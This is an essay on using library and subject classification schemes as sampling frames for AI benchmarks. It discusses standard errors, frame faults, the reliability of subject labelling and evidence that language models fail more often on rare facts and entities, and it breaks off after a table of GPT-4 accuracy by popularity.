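# Subject classification schemes as sampling frames for AI evaluations

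## Evaluation questions as a sample

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. It consists of a fixed set of tasks, very often questions with known answers, and a rule for scoring the responses. Evaluators give a model the tasks and report its score, usually the percentage of correct answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they decide whether to release a model. A release decision can therefore depend in part on a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

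No benchmark contains every question that matters. Someone who reads a model's score on 1,000 medical questions usually wants to know how well the model will answer the medical questions people ask it in practice. The 1,000 questions are a sample, and the score depends on how the benchmark's creators chose them.

One way to choose questions is to use a subject classification scheme, a published, maintained list of subjects, usually arranged as a tree. Libraries shelve books by the Dewey Decimal Classification, indexers label medical articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), and computing and mathematics have their own schemes. An evaluator could draw questions from each subject on such a list instead of collecting whatever questions already exist. Ideally, well-documented subjects would then no longer dominate the score, and failures on rare material would show.

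### What a score estimates

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's mean score over that whole super-population. The observed score s̄ is an estimate of it, and a different draw of questions would have produced a somewhat different estimate. When every answer is simply right or wrong and the benchmark has n questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

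SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

The formula assumes independent draws. Some benchmarks include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get all of them wrong, so the extra questions add less information than independent questions would. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark of this type, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points with the grouping taken into account and 0.44 points without. A question set built from a subject list would need the same correction if its makers first drew subjects and then wrote several questions on each.

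*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes two things a score might mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they must also account for chance in which questions were included. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

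That definition depends on what counts as "similar". In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a benchmark score is an inference, although people often present it as a direct measurement. On their account, benchmark makers draw questions from a distribution that they define only implicitly, through their choices, and then settle on one of many possible wordings for each question. A subject list could make the first step explicit. It would not address the second, which matters because models are sensitive to wording.

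### Populations, frames and samples

Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for far longer than AI evaluators have, and their terms also apply to evaluations. Statistics Canada's introductory guide *Sampling* defines the *target population* as the total population about which a survey has to provide information. For an evaluation, it is all the questions about which the evaluators want to support a conclusion. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) borrows the corresponding principle from educational testing that scores have meaning only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain.

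The *sampling frame* is the list from which surveyors or evaluators draw their sample. A good frame is complete and up to date, has no duplicates and contains nothing from outside the population, but few frames meet all these conditions. In Statistics Canada's example, interviewers select households from a list of telephone numbers, so households without a telephone cannot enter the sample and the results do not apply to them.

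A large sample does not correct for a bad sampling frame. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. According to Thompson (2021), in *Simple and Systematic Random Sampling*, the magazine used telephone books and car registration lists as its frame, sent out 10 million postcards and got 2.3 million back. The frame was probably not the only cause of the error, since more than three quarters of the postcards never came back. Miller's formula would give a sample of that size a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, because the standard error measures only the random variation from drawing a sample, in benchmarks as well as polls.

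Evaluators can draw a sample from a frame in several ways. A *convenience sample* consists of the units that are easiest to obtain. In a *random sample*, units are selected by chance, and every unit on the frame has a known, positive probability of being selected. For a *stratified sample*, designers divide the population into groups, called *strata*, and draw an independent sample from each. Statistics Canada advises making each stratum as uniform as possible in whatever the survey measures. When a survey has to report on separate domains, such as provinces, the agency recommends strata that follow those domains. An evaluator who wants to report on separate subjects has the same reason to stratify by subject. Each stratum would then usually be one *class*, meaning one subject in a classification scheme, at whatever level of the tree the evaluator uses.

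In the material from which questions come, a few things appear in an enormous number of documents and most things appear in very few. When things are ranked by how many documents they appear in, the *head* is the frequently documented end and the *tail* is the rarely documented end. It matters whether the ranking is of facts, entities (people, places, organisations and the like) or subjects, because the results differ. Napoleon is a head entity, but what he paid for a particular pair of boots is a tail fact. The study of mosses is a tail subject compared with contract law, but it still has textbook facts that every student of mosses knows.

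### How benchmark makers choose their questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of actual benchmark practice. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these and passed 522 to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445 and recorded how the makers of each benchmark had defined, built and scored it. The method leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some influential ones.

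Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. As an example of the problem with convenience sampling, they cite the reuse of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME does not allow calculators, so its setters pick numbers that a student can handle on paper. A model's results on those questions would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with. The objection would hold even if newer models handled larger numbers well, because the exam has hardly any questions that test this.

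The percentages are less certain than they look. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bean and colleagues say that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and *another* 27.0% used it as part of their strategy, which would total 39.3%. They also give the 17.1% there as the figure for random sampling, without mentioning stratified sampling. The reviewers also found the sampling method hard to label. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers as a check, and their answers on this item overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.122, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. This was the second lowest score among the 30 items checked.

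It is unclear whether a quarter or two fifths of benchmarks use convenience sampling at least in part. It seems safer to say that random selection is the exception. The most common approach, used at least in part by 55.2% of the benchmarks, was what Bean and colleagues call targeted sampling, in which the makers define a space of tasks and pick items within it strategically. This can produce a sensible spread of questions, but no item has a known probability of selection, so generalising from the sample to the target population depends on the makers' judgement.

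Published guidance has started to call for more attention to how evaluation questions are selected and what they cover. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tell researchers to describe and justify how they selected a benchmark's problems and, if they did not use probability sampling, to discuss how far their conclusions generalise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to consider how well a benchmark covers the space of relevant tasks, and adds that more diverse items support broader inferences. Neither recommendation includes a list of the problems or tasks that a benchmark could cover.

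### The same model with two scores

The mix of subjects in a benchmark can affect a model's overall score. Suppose the questions fall into three groups of subjects, and a model does well on the first, fairly well on the second and badly on the third. The *weight* of a group is the share that its result has in the overall score.

| Group of subjects | Accuracy | Weight in the benchmark as built | Points contributed | Equal weight | Points contributed |
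|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 95% | 70% | 66.5 | 1/3 | 31⅔ |
| Moderately documented | 80% | 25% | 20 | 1/3 | 26⅔ |
| Thinly documented | 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 1/3 | 16⅔ |
| Overall score | | | 89% | | 75% |

The same model with the same answers scores 89% with the first set of weights and 75% with the second.

The right estimate depends on the target population. If that population is the questions that some group of users will ask, and 70% of those concern well-documented subjects, then 89% is the right estimate. Equal weights also reflect a choice, because they make one question in the thin group count 14 times as much as one in the well-documented group. An evaluator might want that, for instance because users are least able to spot a wrong answer in the thin group. A sampling method cannot determine which target population to use, so the evaluator has to choose it.

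Weights can also change which model comes out ahead. A second model that scored 97%, 84% and 20% on the three groups would beat the first by 89.9% to 89% with the original weights, but lose by 67% to 75% with equal weights.

The overall score also changes little when accuracy in the thin group changes. If the first model improved there from 50% to 80%, its score on the benchmark as built would rise by 1.5 points, which is less than the margin of error on 1,000 questions. Scoring the thin group separately is of limited help, because it contains only 50 questions, and an observed accuracy of 50% on 50 questions is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 64%. But a group's weight in the overall score need not equal its share of the questions, so evaluators can include 300 questions from the thin group and still count it as 5% of the total. The *allocation* is the rule for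 how many questions each stratum gets.

Real benchmarks also have groups of questions that differ in difficulty. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions. A version with more chemistry would presumably have given lower scores.

### The argument for subject schemes

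In the example, the three groups were given. In practice, someone has to supply them, and a classification scheme is a ready-made list of groups. It is an unusual sampling frame, though, because it lists subjects rather than the questions an evaluator needs.

Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* describes an area frame as usually a hierarchy of geographical units, each of which subdivides into the units of the next level down. Surveyors select areas from the frame and then have to find the people who live there. In its example of a rural town in Quebec, surveyors would know from the frame which roads to visit, but they would still have to find out the names and addresses on each road. Similarly, an evaluator can use a classification scheme to select a subject but still has to find or write the questions.

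The argument for using one anyway has five premises:

1. Present question sets over-weight some subjects.
2. Models fail more often on rare material.
3. Subject classes separate rare material from common material well enough.
4. Evaluators can write and grade sound questions in sparse classes, meaning those with little documentation.
5. An affordable number of questions per class is enough to reveal the failures.

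If all five hold, drawing questions class by class will expose failures that current benchmarks miss, at a cost evaluators can afford. Each is a matter of degree and may hold for one scheme or field but not another.

The first premise requires a target population, because a subject has too much weight only relative to the weight it should have. That excess weight affects the overall score only if the second premise also holds. If the model in the example had scored 90% on every group, its overall score would have been 90% under any set of weights.

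Only the third premise is specific to classification schemes. Rarity is mainly a property of facts and entities, whereas a scheme sorts subjects. If one question in ten in every class were about a rare fact, spreading the questions evenly over the classes would leave the share of rare facts at one in ten. The scheme helps only if rare material is concentrated in some classes, or if evaluators can use the classes to find it.

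The fourth premise concerns the people who prepare the questions. A sparse class by definition has few documents to check an answer against, and it probably has few specialists who could check it. If its questions contain more mistakes than those in other classes, a low score may result from the mistakes and be weak evidence about the model.

The fifth concerns cost and sample size. Ten questions per class in a scheme with 1,000 classes make 10,000 questions. Yet in any one class, an observed accuracy of 50% on ten questions has a standard error of about 16 points, which is too large to distinguish a class in which the model does very badly from one in which it is mediocre. Evaluators can merge classes to have more questions in each, but every merger mixes some rare material back in with common material.

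## Subject classification schemes as lists to sample from

Librarians and indexers built the existing subject schemes to help people file and find documents. Each scheme's purpose affects which subjects it lists, how finely it divides them and how often the same subject appears. These choices also affect any set of evaluation questions drawn from the scheme.

### The main schemes

The Dewey Decimal Classification, first published by the American librarian Melvil Dewey in 1876, is the most widely used library classification. According to Hjørland's *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, it has ten main classes, each with up to ten divisions, each with up to ten sections. This gives at most 1,000 three-digit numbers, which can be subdivided, in theory without limit, by adding digits after a decimal point. The scheme sorts books by discipline, so a single topic can appear in many places. A book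 about water may belong under chemistry, geology, economics, religion or another discipline, depending on which one its author wrote it for.

The Library of Congress developed a separate classification for its own collection, with 21 lettered classes at the top level. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) used it to label about a million books from Harvard's library, but with 20 classes, because E and F have the same name, "History of the Americas".

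*General Classification for Digital Knowledge* (2026) describes a general classification of this kind as giving every work one address in one linear order, since a book can stand in only one place on a shelf. A MeSH heading, by contrast, can appear at several places in the hierarchy. *The MeSH® Tree Structures* shows 16 main branches, including anatomy, diseases, health care and geographic locations. World of Taxonomy's *MeSH*, an entry in a third-party directory, lists 31,124 codes as of April 2026.

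Two other schemes each cover one field in more detail. The ACM Computing Classification System (ACM CCS) is the standard scheme for computer science papers, and *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) counted 2,113 nodes in it. The two main reviewing services in mathematics jointly publish the Mathematics Subject Classification, whose latest version is MSC2020. The counts for it below come from *Using General Large Language Models to Classify Mathematical Documents* (Ion and Watt, 2024).

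| Scheme | What it arranges | Top level | Lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Books in general libraries | 10 | Up to 100, then up to 1,000, then decimals |
| Library of Congress | The library's own collection | 21 | Several, of varying depth |
| MeSH | Medical articles | 16 | 31,124 codes in all |
| ACM CCS | Computer science papers | 13 | 84, 543, 1,087 and 386 |
| MSC2020 | Mathematics papers | 63 | 529 and 6,022 |

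The computing scheme has fewer nodes at its fifth level than at its fourth because only some branches go that deep. An evaluator who drew from all 2,113 nodes could pick both a broad subject and one of its subdivisions. Drawing only from the ends of the branches avoids this, but it mixes subjects of very different breadth. A phrase like "one question per class" is unclear unless the evaluator states which level the classes come from.

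### Literary warrant

Dewey's editors decide which subjects get a class by *literary warrant*, which means that a class exists because a body of literature on its subject exists. A scheme that follows this rule leaves out any bone that nobody has written about, even if an anatomical atlas lists it. One former editor, whom Hjørland quotes, wrote that "a number without a book is wasted effort". Another editor, Benjamin Custer, said in 1965 that the editors presumed in favour of subdividing a number if American libraries held more than ten to twenty titles on specific topics within it.

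This rule gives more classes to subjects that are already well documented. Suppose editors split every class as soon as it holds more than 20 titles. A field with 2,000 titles would end up with at least 100 classes, and a field with 40 titles might have only two. An evaluator who wrote one question for each of the finest classes would give the first field about 50 times as many questions as the second, and it also has 50 times as many titles. Sampling evenly over the finest classes could therefore reproduce much of the imbalance that the evaluator hoped to remove.

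The choice of level can matter as much as the choice of scheme. Sampling evenly has a much stronger effect at the top of the tree. In the Harvard collection, Cargnelutti and colleagues found 255,665 volumes in language and literature and 5,482 in naval science, a ratio of about 47 to 1. Writing the same number of questions for each top-level class would give the two equal weight. But a top-level class is so broad that its questions may all come from its best-known parts.

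Real schemes do not follow the rule as strictly as the example assumes. Hjørland knows of no study of how Dewey's editors have applied it, and gives exceptions in both directions. Knowledge organization, Hjørland's field, is the subject of many English-language books but does not appear in the 2011 edition, while some Dewey numbers for groups of birds match no books in the Library of Congress's catalogue.

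The American Mathematical Society designed the mathematics scheme in the 1970s, also to help people find their way through a growing literature (Schöneberg and Sperber, 2014, *POS Tagging and its Applications for Mathematics*). The database zbMATH lists 35,958 publications for 1975, and the designers created more than 5,000 classes, so each class would have received about seven publications that year on average.

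Literary warrant also depends on whose documents count. Dewey's editors consult the catalogue of the Library of Congress and the combined catalogue of OCLC, the organisation that publishes Dewey. Hjørland cites a 2006 study that had difficulty with the music of Trinidad and Tobago because local literary warrant was often missing. Many people know this music well, but a scheme may have no suitable class from which to draw a question about it.

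### Frame, quota or label

An evaluator can use a scheme in three ways, and they support different conclusions.

An evaluator who uses the scheme as a *frame* draws classes from it at random, then finds or writes questions in each. If an evaluator drew 300 of the 6,022 most specific mathematics classes this way, every class would have about a 5% chance of selection, and the results would support an estimate for the classes that were not drawn. The choice of questions within a class still depends on the writer's judgement unless the evaluator randomizes that step too.

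An evaluator who uses the scheme as a *quota* fills each class with a set number of questions, which can come from any source. MSC-180, a set of theorem-proving problems spread over branches of the mathematics scheme, is close to this design. A quota guarantees that no class is empty, but the questions in each class may still be whichever ones were easiest to get. Quotas are also practical only at coarse levels, because filling 6,022 classes would require a very large question set, while filling 63 is a modest job.

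A classification scheme can be used to label existing questions by subject. Researchers have similarly mapped benchmarks onto O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Labelling can show that a benchmark has no questions on some subject, but it does not by itself add those questions.

No published evaluation appears to have used a whole library scheme as a frame. The nearest is *SHELF* (2026), a set of synthetic documents labelled with 21 broad Library of Congress classes. It tests whether a model can identify a document's class, whereas an evaluation that used the scheme as a frame would draw its questions from the classes. *SHELF* also reports that the best-known collection of tests for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting, has 1,451 task definitions, none of them for Dewey, the Library of Congress or cataloguing.

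*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* builds its questions from complete schemes, including the computing one, but the questions are about the schemes themselves, such as whether one category belongs under another. A model could correctly place a topic under cryptography without being able to answer questions about that topic.

### Faults in the list

The survey statistician Leslie Kish distinguished four faults in sampling frames: missing elements, duplicate listings, clusters and foreign elements. Subject schemes have all four faults, some of which are much easier to repair than others.

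**Missing elements**, such as new fields, belong to the target population but do not appear on the list. The National Library of Medicine, which maintains MeSH, gives the example of a newly discovered streptococcal bacterium. Until it has its own heading, indexers put articles about it under the broader heading *Streptococcus*. A question writer given that heading could still ask about the new bacterium, but would probably think first of the familiar species. MSC2020 has codes ending in 99 for topics that belong in a section but match none of its listed subjects. These codes cover unlisted topics without identifying them for the evaluator.

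Well-established subjects can be missing too. *Medical Subject Headings* describes the 2008 file of MeSH tree positions, which left out "Male" and "Female" because they had no position in the tree. The scheme of the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), a database of research publications, has no detailed subjects under Arts and Humanities.

Updating a scheme fixes some gaps, but editors have reason to go slowly, because any change to the meaning of a Dewey number can force libraries to relabel books. Dewey defended what he called the "integrity of numbers" even when it left the scheme behind current knowledge. Later editors put keeping up with knowledge first, though according to Hjørland the old principle still influences every revision.

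**Duplicate listings** give one element several chances of selection. The MeSH file has one line for each tree position, so a heading with three positions has three lines. A heading on k of the file's N lines has a k/N chance of selection on any single draw, so a heading with three positions is three times as likely to be drawn as a heading with one. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing from a list of unique headings, or correct for it afterwards by weighting the result for the three-position heading by one third. The first method is easy because, as the National Library of Medicine's *Using Medical Subject Headings (MeSH®) in Cataloging* explains, every heading has a unique identifier.

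Other duplicates have no shared identifier. The mathematics scheme lists the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, under both partial differential equations and fluid mechanics. A question on them could enter an evaluation through either class, and the evaluator would have to read the classes to notice the overlap. Treating all 21 letters of the Library of Congress scheme as separate subjects would give the history of the Americas two shares. *Prompting or Fine-tuning?* (2023), which used the computing scheme to test automatic methods of building such trees, reports that some nodes in its data have more than one parent.

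**Clusters** are single listings that stand for many elements. Every subject class is a cluster of possible questions, and the problem is that the clusters are unequal. Dewey's religion class is the best-known example. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) count six of its ten divisions as Christian, while a single division, 290, covers the other religions. With ten questions per division, an evaluation would have 60 questions on Christianity and ten on all other religions combined. The divisions would be equally represented, but the religion score would depend mainly on Christianity. An evaluator could sample from the subdivisions of 290 instead, but would have to justify using a different level there than in the rest of the scheme.

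**Foreign elements** are listings that contain nothing from the target population. One of the 16 MeSH branches covers the characteristics of publications, and the mathematics scheme has codes for reference works, computer programs and conference proceedings. These help people find documents, but an evaluator who wants questions about medicine or mathematics can discard any that appear in the sample.

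It is harder to decide whether to keep Dewey's bird numbers that have no books. These classes are empty for a librarian, but the birds exist and someone could ask about them. An evaluator should keep these classes if the target population includes questions about poorly documented animals, although writing questions with reliable answers would probably be hardest there.

Missing elements are the most serious fault in a list used to find failures on rare material. An evaluator can detect duplicates and foreign elements by inspecting the list, and can divide an oversized cluster, but cannot tell from the list alone what is missing. Under literary warrant, the subjects with the fewest documents are the most likely to be missing. A scheme can therefore help an evaluator reach beyond the most popular subjects and still omit the rarest ones.

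### How reliably people and models assign classes

If two people would put the same question in different classes, a difference in a model's accuracy between those classes is hard to interpret. This matters most when the scheme is used to label questions, because the evaluator has no other evidence of their subject. It also matters when the scheme is used as a sampling frame or to set quotas, since a question written for one class may belong in another, usually a related class that is better documented.

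The most direct evidence on Dewey comes from Barrett and colleagues. They hired 12 people to label the topics of 9,124 English sentences and 1,796 five-sentence passages from sources that included conversations, textbooks, interviews and fiction. Three people labelled each item, first with one of Dewey's ten main classes and then with one of its 100 divisions. They could also answer that an item had no topic. In the time left over, the labellers used the 1,000 sections to label a smaller set of 904 sentences and 172 passages.

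The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected score on which 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Level of Dewey | Kappa for single sentences | Kappa for five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 main classes | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 divisions | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 sections | 0.32 | 0.26 |

People agreed less on the finer levels when they had more text to read, which Barrett and colleagues attribute to the "no topic" answer. People often agreed that a short sentence had no topic, but with more context they chose actual topics, and their choices were spread over many classes. The figures for single sentences therefore overstate agreement about subjects.

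These figures probably understate the agreement to expect in evaluation work. The annotators were not trained cataloguers, and the researchers did little to align their judgements because they wanted to study people's intuitions. An exam question also has a clearer subject than a line of conversation. But agreement fell between ten classes and 1,000, which would be a problem for any evaluator who wanted to use the finer levels, where rare subjects begin to separate from common ones.

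Professional services can check the codes that authors choose. For the mathematics scheme, Schöneberg and Sperber say that a reviewer and an editor do this, which should reduce individual quirks. They still call the assignment of codes subjective, and in 2014 they knew of no serious analysis of its reliability.

Labelling thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so evaluators will want models to do it. The results so far depend heavily on the scheme, the level and the kind of document. Ion and Watt gave ChatGPT 3.5 the titles and abstracts of 56 mathematics papers, and its main classification matched the existing top-level codes for 34 of them, or about 60%. They examined the other 22 and judged the model's choice better in most cases, so the match rate partly reflects faults in the existing codes.

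Holstrom, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, asked ChatGPT and Copilot to catalogue 40 items, including ten well-known books, ten more obscure ones and ten invented titles. For items with a Library of Congress record, the chatbots' Dewey and Library of Congress class numbers matched the record 90% of the time. Some of the matches were probably copied, since in one case Copilot cited a web page that contained the book's class number. The numbers matched in 39 of 40 cases for the well-known books and 33 of 40 for the obscure ones, as one would expect if the chatbots relied partly on existing records.

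The chatbots did worse with subject headings, often making up terms that are not on the official list. They did this for 40.8% of Copilot's Library of Congress headings and 25.9% of ChatGPT's. *Better Recommendations* (2025) describes another test from that year, in which three chatbots did poorly overall and worst on class numbers. The two tests gave different results for class numbers, perhaps partly because the chatbots differed in how easily they could look up existing records. A chatbot classifying a newly written evaluation question would have no catalogue record to copy.

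Accuracy also drops at finer levels of a scheme. Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, had four open models from 2024 classify 24,911 research papers by the ORKG scheme. The best accuracy was 90.1% for the four broad domains, 80.5% for the 14 subjects and about 50% for the 40 topics. Their scoring was lenient because an answer could count as correct if its wording or meaning was close enough to the right label. They also removed subjects with fewer than 100 papers before the test, so the results don't cover the rarest subjects in the collection.

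Barrett and colleagues kept the rare topics and trained a classifier on the annotators' majority labels for Dewey's 100 divisions. It labeled 64.6% of single sentences correctly, but its macro-F1 score was only 18.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a class's items that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Macro-F1 averages this over all classes, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal that the classifier had learned the common topics but was failing on many of the others.

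Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small classifier to assign records to one of only 20 top-level classes. It matched the existing labels for 97.8% of 1,000 test records. They warn that this figure measures how well the classifier reproduced existing patterns, not whether the labels are right. Librarians did not review the results volume by volume.

All of these tests used models now well behind the best available, and current models would very likely do better. But better models cannot settle cases where competent people disagree about the right class. An evaluator who uses a model to label questions could have people check a sample from every class, with extra attention to the sparse ones, and report agreement for each class.

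### Merging and remapping a scheme

People who use Dewey-style codes on a large scale have sometimes changed them. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 900 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of books and papers for training language models. A small model gave each document a Dewey-style code, and the researchers then merged the codes into nine broad disciplines. They said that Dewey's divisions were too fine for their purpose and that parts of the scheme reflected older disciplines that no longer match present ones. The follow-up paper, *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), uses the same approach.

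The new groups solve some problems and create others. Computer science, which Dewey places in the first ten of its 1,000 numbers, becomes one of the nine disciplines. But biology contains only the numbers 570 to 579, while botany and zoology go to "other STEM" with astronomy and geography. Religion, law, economics, music, literature and history are all in a single group for the humanities and social sciences. That group accounts for 59% of the tokens in the books, compared with 1.9% for physics.

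Such broad groups may be good enough for managing training data. Qin and colleagues also generated 150,000 test questions, but they started from individual documents, so they did not use the classes as a sampling frame. An evaluator who drew equally from the nine groups would give physics as many questions as the humanities and social sciences combined. Within that combined group, a model could get every question about a little-documented religion wrong with little effect on the group's score.

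## Rare facts and rare entities

The second premise is that models fail more often on rare material. Most of the evidence comes from *closed-book* question answering, in which a model answers short factual questions without a search engine or any supplied text. Researchers use the term "long tail" for at least four different things.

### Four kinds of tail

Studies of factual knowledge usually break a fact into an entity, a relation and a second entity or value. In "Dante was born in Florence", the entities are Dante and Florence, and the relation is place of birth.

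A *rare fact*, such as the price of Napoleon's boots, can be about a very famous entity. A *rare entity* is one that few documents mention. Love and Money, a band from Glasgow, is a much rarer entity than Oasis, so almost any fact about it is rare too. A *rare relation* is a type of connection that few facts share, such as "sister college". Place of birth is a common relation, because nearly every person in an encyclopedia has one. A *thinly documented subject* is a whole field that few documents cover, such as the study of mosses.

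Even this list is incomplete. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. The survey includes little-used languages and dialects, cultures with a small presence online, specialised fields, and very recent or mostly forgotten events. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the tail.

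### Measuring rarity

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of documents in a model's training data that state it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, approximated that number by counting the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Linking the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to the entities they refer to took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

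The count is rough because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the other 40% contained nothing useful.

This method also needs access to the training data, which most leading companies keep private. A public collection of text may be an adequate substitute. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, most of which concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. The collections might agree less about much rarer facts.

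Mentions of a single entity are easier to count. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts them in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data behind OLMo, an open model. Names can still be ambiguous ("us" can mean the United States or be a pronoun), so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check each entity's alternative names.

Counting the documents that mention an entity does not separate common facts about it from rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned either entity alone. An entity's fame would therefore not help a model answer questions about rare facts involving it.

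Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page instead. Page views are free and easy to get, and they can be used even for models whose training data is secret. But they measure readers' interest, which can jump when someone dies or a film comes out, even though the stock of documents hardly changes. They are also unavailable for anything without a Wikipedia page. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also rely on page views and call them a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

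Other researchers count entries in a *knowledge graph*, a database of entities and the relations between them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks entities by their number of statements in such a database. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses views or votes where available and otherwise counts the facts or authored works recorded for an entity. These numbers depend on what the database's editors chose to record. An entity imported from an official register may have many statements but almost no prose written about it.

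*ShadowBench* (2026) combines page views, the number of references and the length of the Wikipedia article into one score. It leaves out articles with fewer than 15 sentences, which removes many of the most obscure entities before the ranking starts.

The studies also draw the line between head and tail in different places.

| Study | Ranked by | What counts as the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (films) | Votes on the film database IMDb | The least popular titles that together hold a third of all votes, which is 99.94% of titles |
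| *Beyond Questions* | Statements in a knowledge graph | Entities with fewer than 20 statements, which is 62% of them |
| Calderon and colleagues | Page views | The bottom 20% of sampled Wikipedia pages |
| *ShadowBench* | Combined score | The bottom 10% of articles that are long enough |

"Tail" scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. None of these rankings applies to subjects either. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It searched the medical database PubMed for the terms in its questions and averaged the number of results for each category, such as hormones or symptoms. Accuracy tended to be lower in categories with lower averages. These averages could help an evaluator find sparse classes, although a category with a low average can still contain some very well-documented terms.

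### The first results

Kandpal and colleagues tested models with between 125 million and 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest open model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000.

Questions about rare facts were not inherently harder. The researchers measured how accurately people answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when they could read the relevant text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern.

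In an experiment, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions and retrained the model. The retrained model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few to begin with. The deletions removed about 30% of the training data, which made the retrained model slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why accuracy fell most on the questions that lost the most documents. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents causes much of the difference in accuracy.

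Mallen and colleagues also found that larger models did better mainly on popular questions. They tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that they generated from a knowledge graph using 16 relations. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

The two groups disagreed about whether larger models do better on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the scale needed.) Part of the disagreement may come from the questions they used. Mallen and colleagues found that Natural Questions mostly concerns popular entities, so its rare questions may be less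 obscure than the rarest ones in PopQA.

PopQA also shows that guessable questions can hide models' weak recall of facts about rare entities. On questions about which country something was in, accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity, probably because models could guess the country from the name. On questions about a film's director, who is hard to guess from the title, accuracy rose clearly with popularity. An evaluator who fills a sparse class with guessable questions will find few failures there.

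These results also do not apply directly to a model that can search. A 2.7-billion-parameter model beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions when Mallen and colleagues gave it one retrieved paragraph per question. Search does not remove the problem completely, since Kandpal and colleagues found that their search tool was somewhat worse at finding the right passage for rarer facts.

Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on a larger set of 18,171 questions. They divided entities into head, torso and tail groups, each with about a third of the total popularity, and let the models answer "unsure". GPT-4 had the highest overall accuracy, at 31%.

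| Source of questions | GPT-4 accuracy, head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
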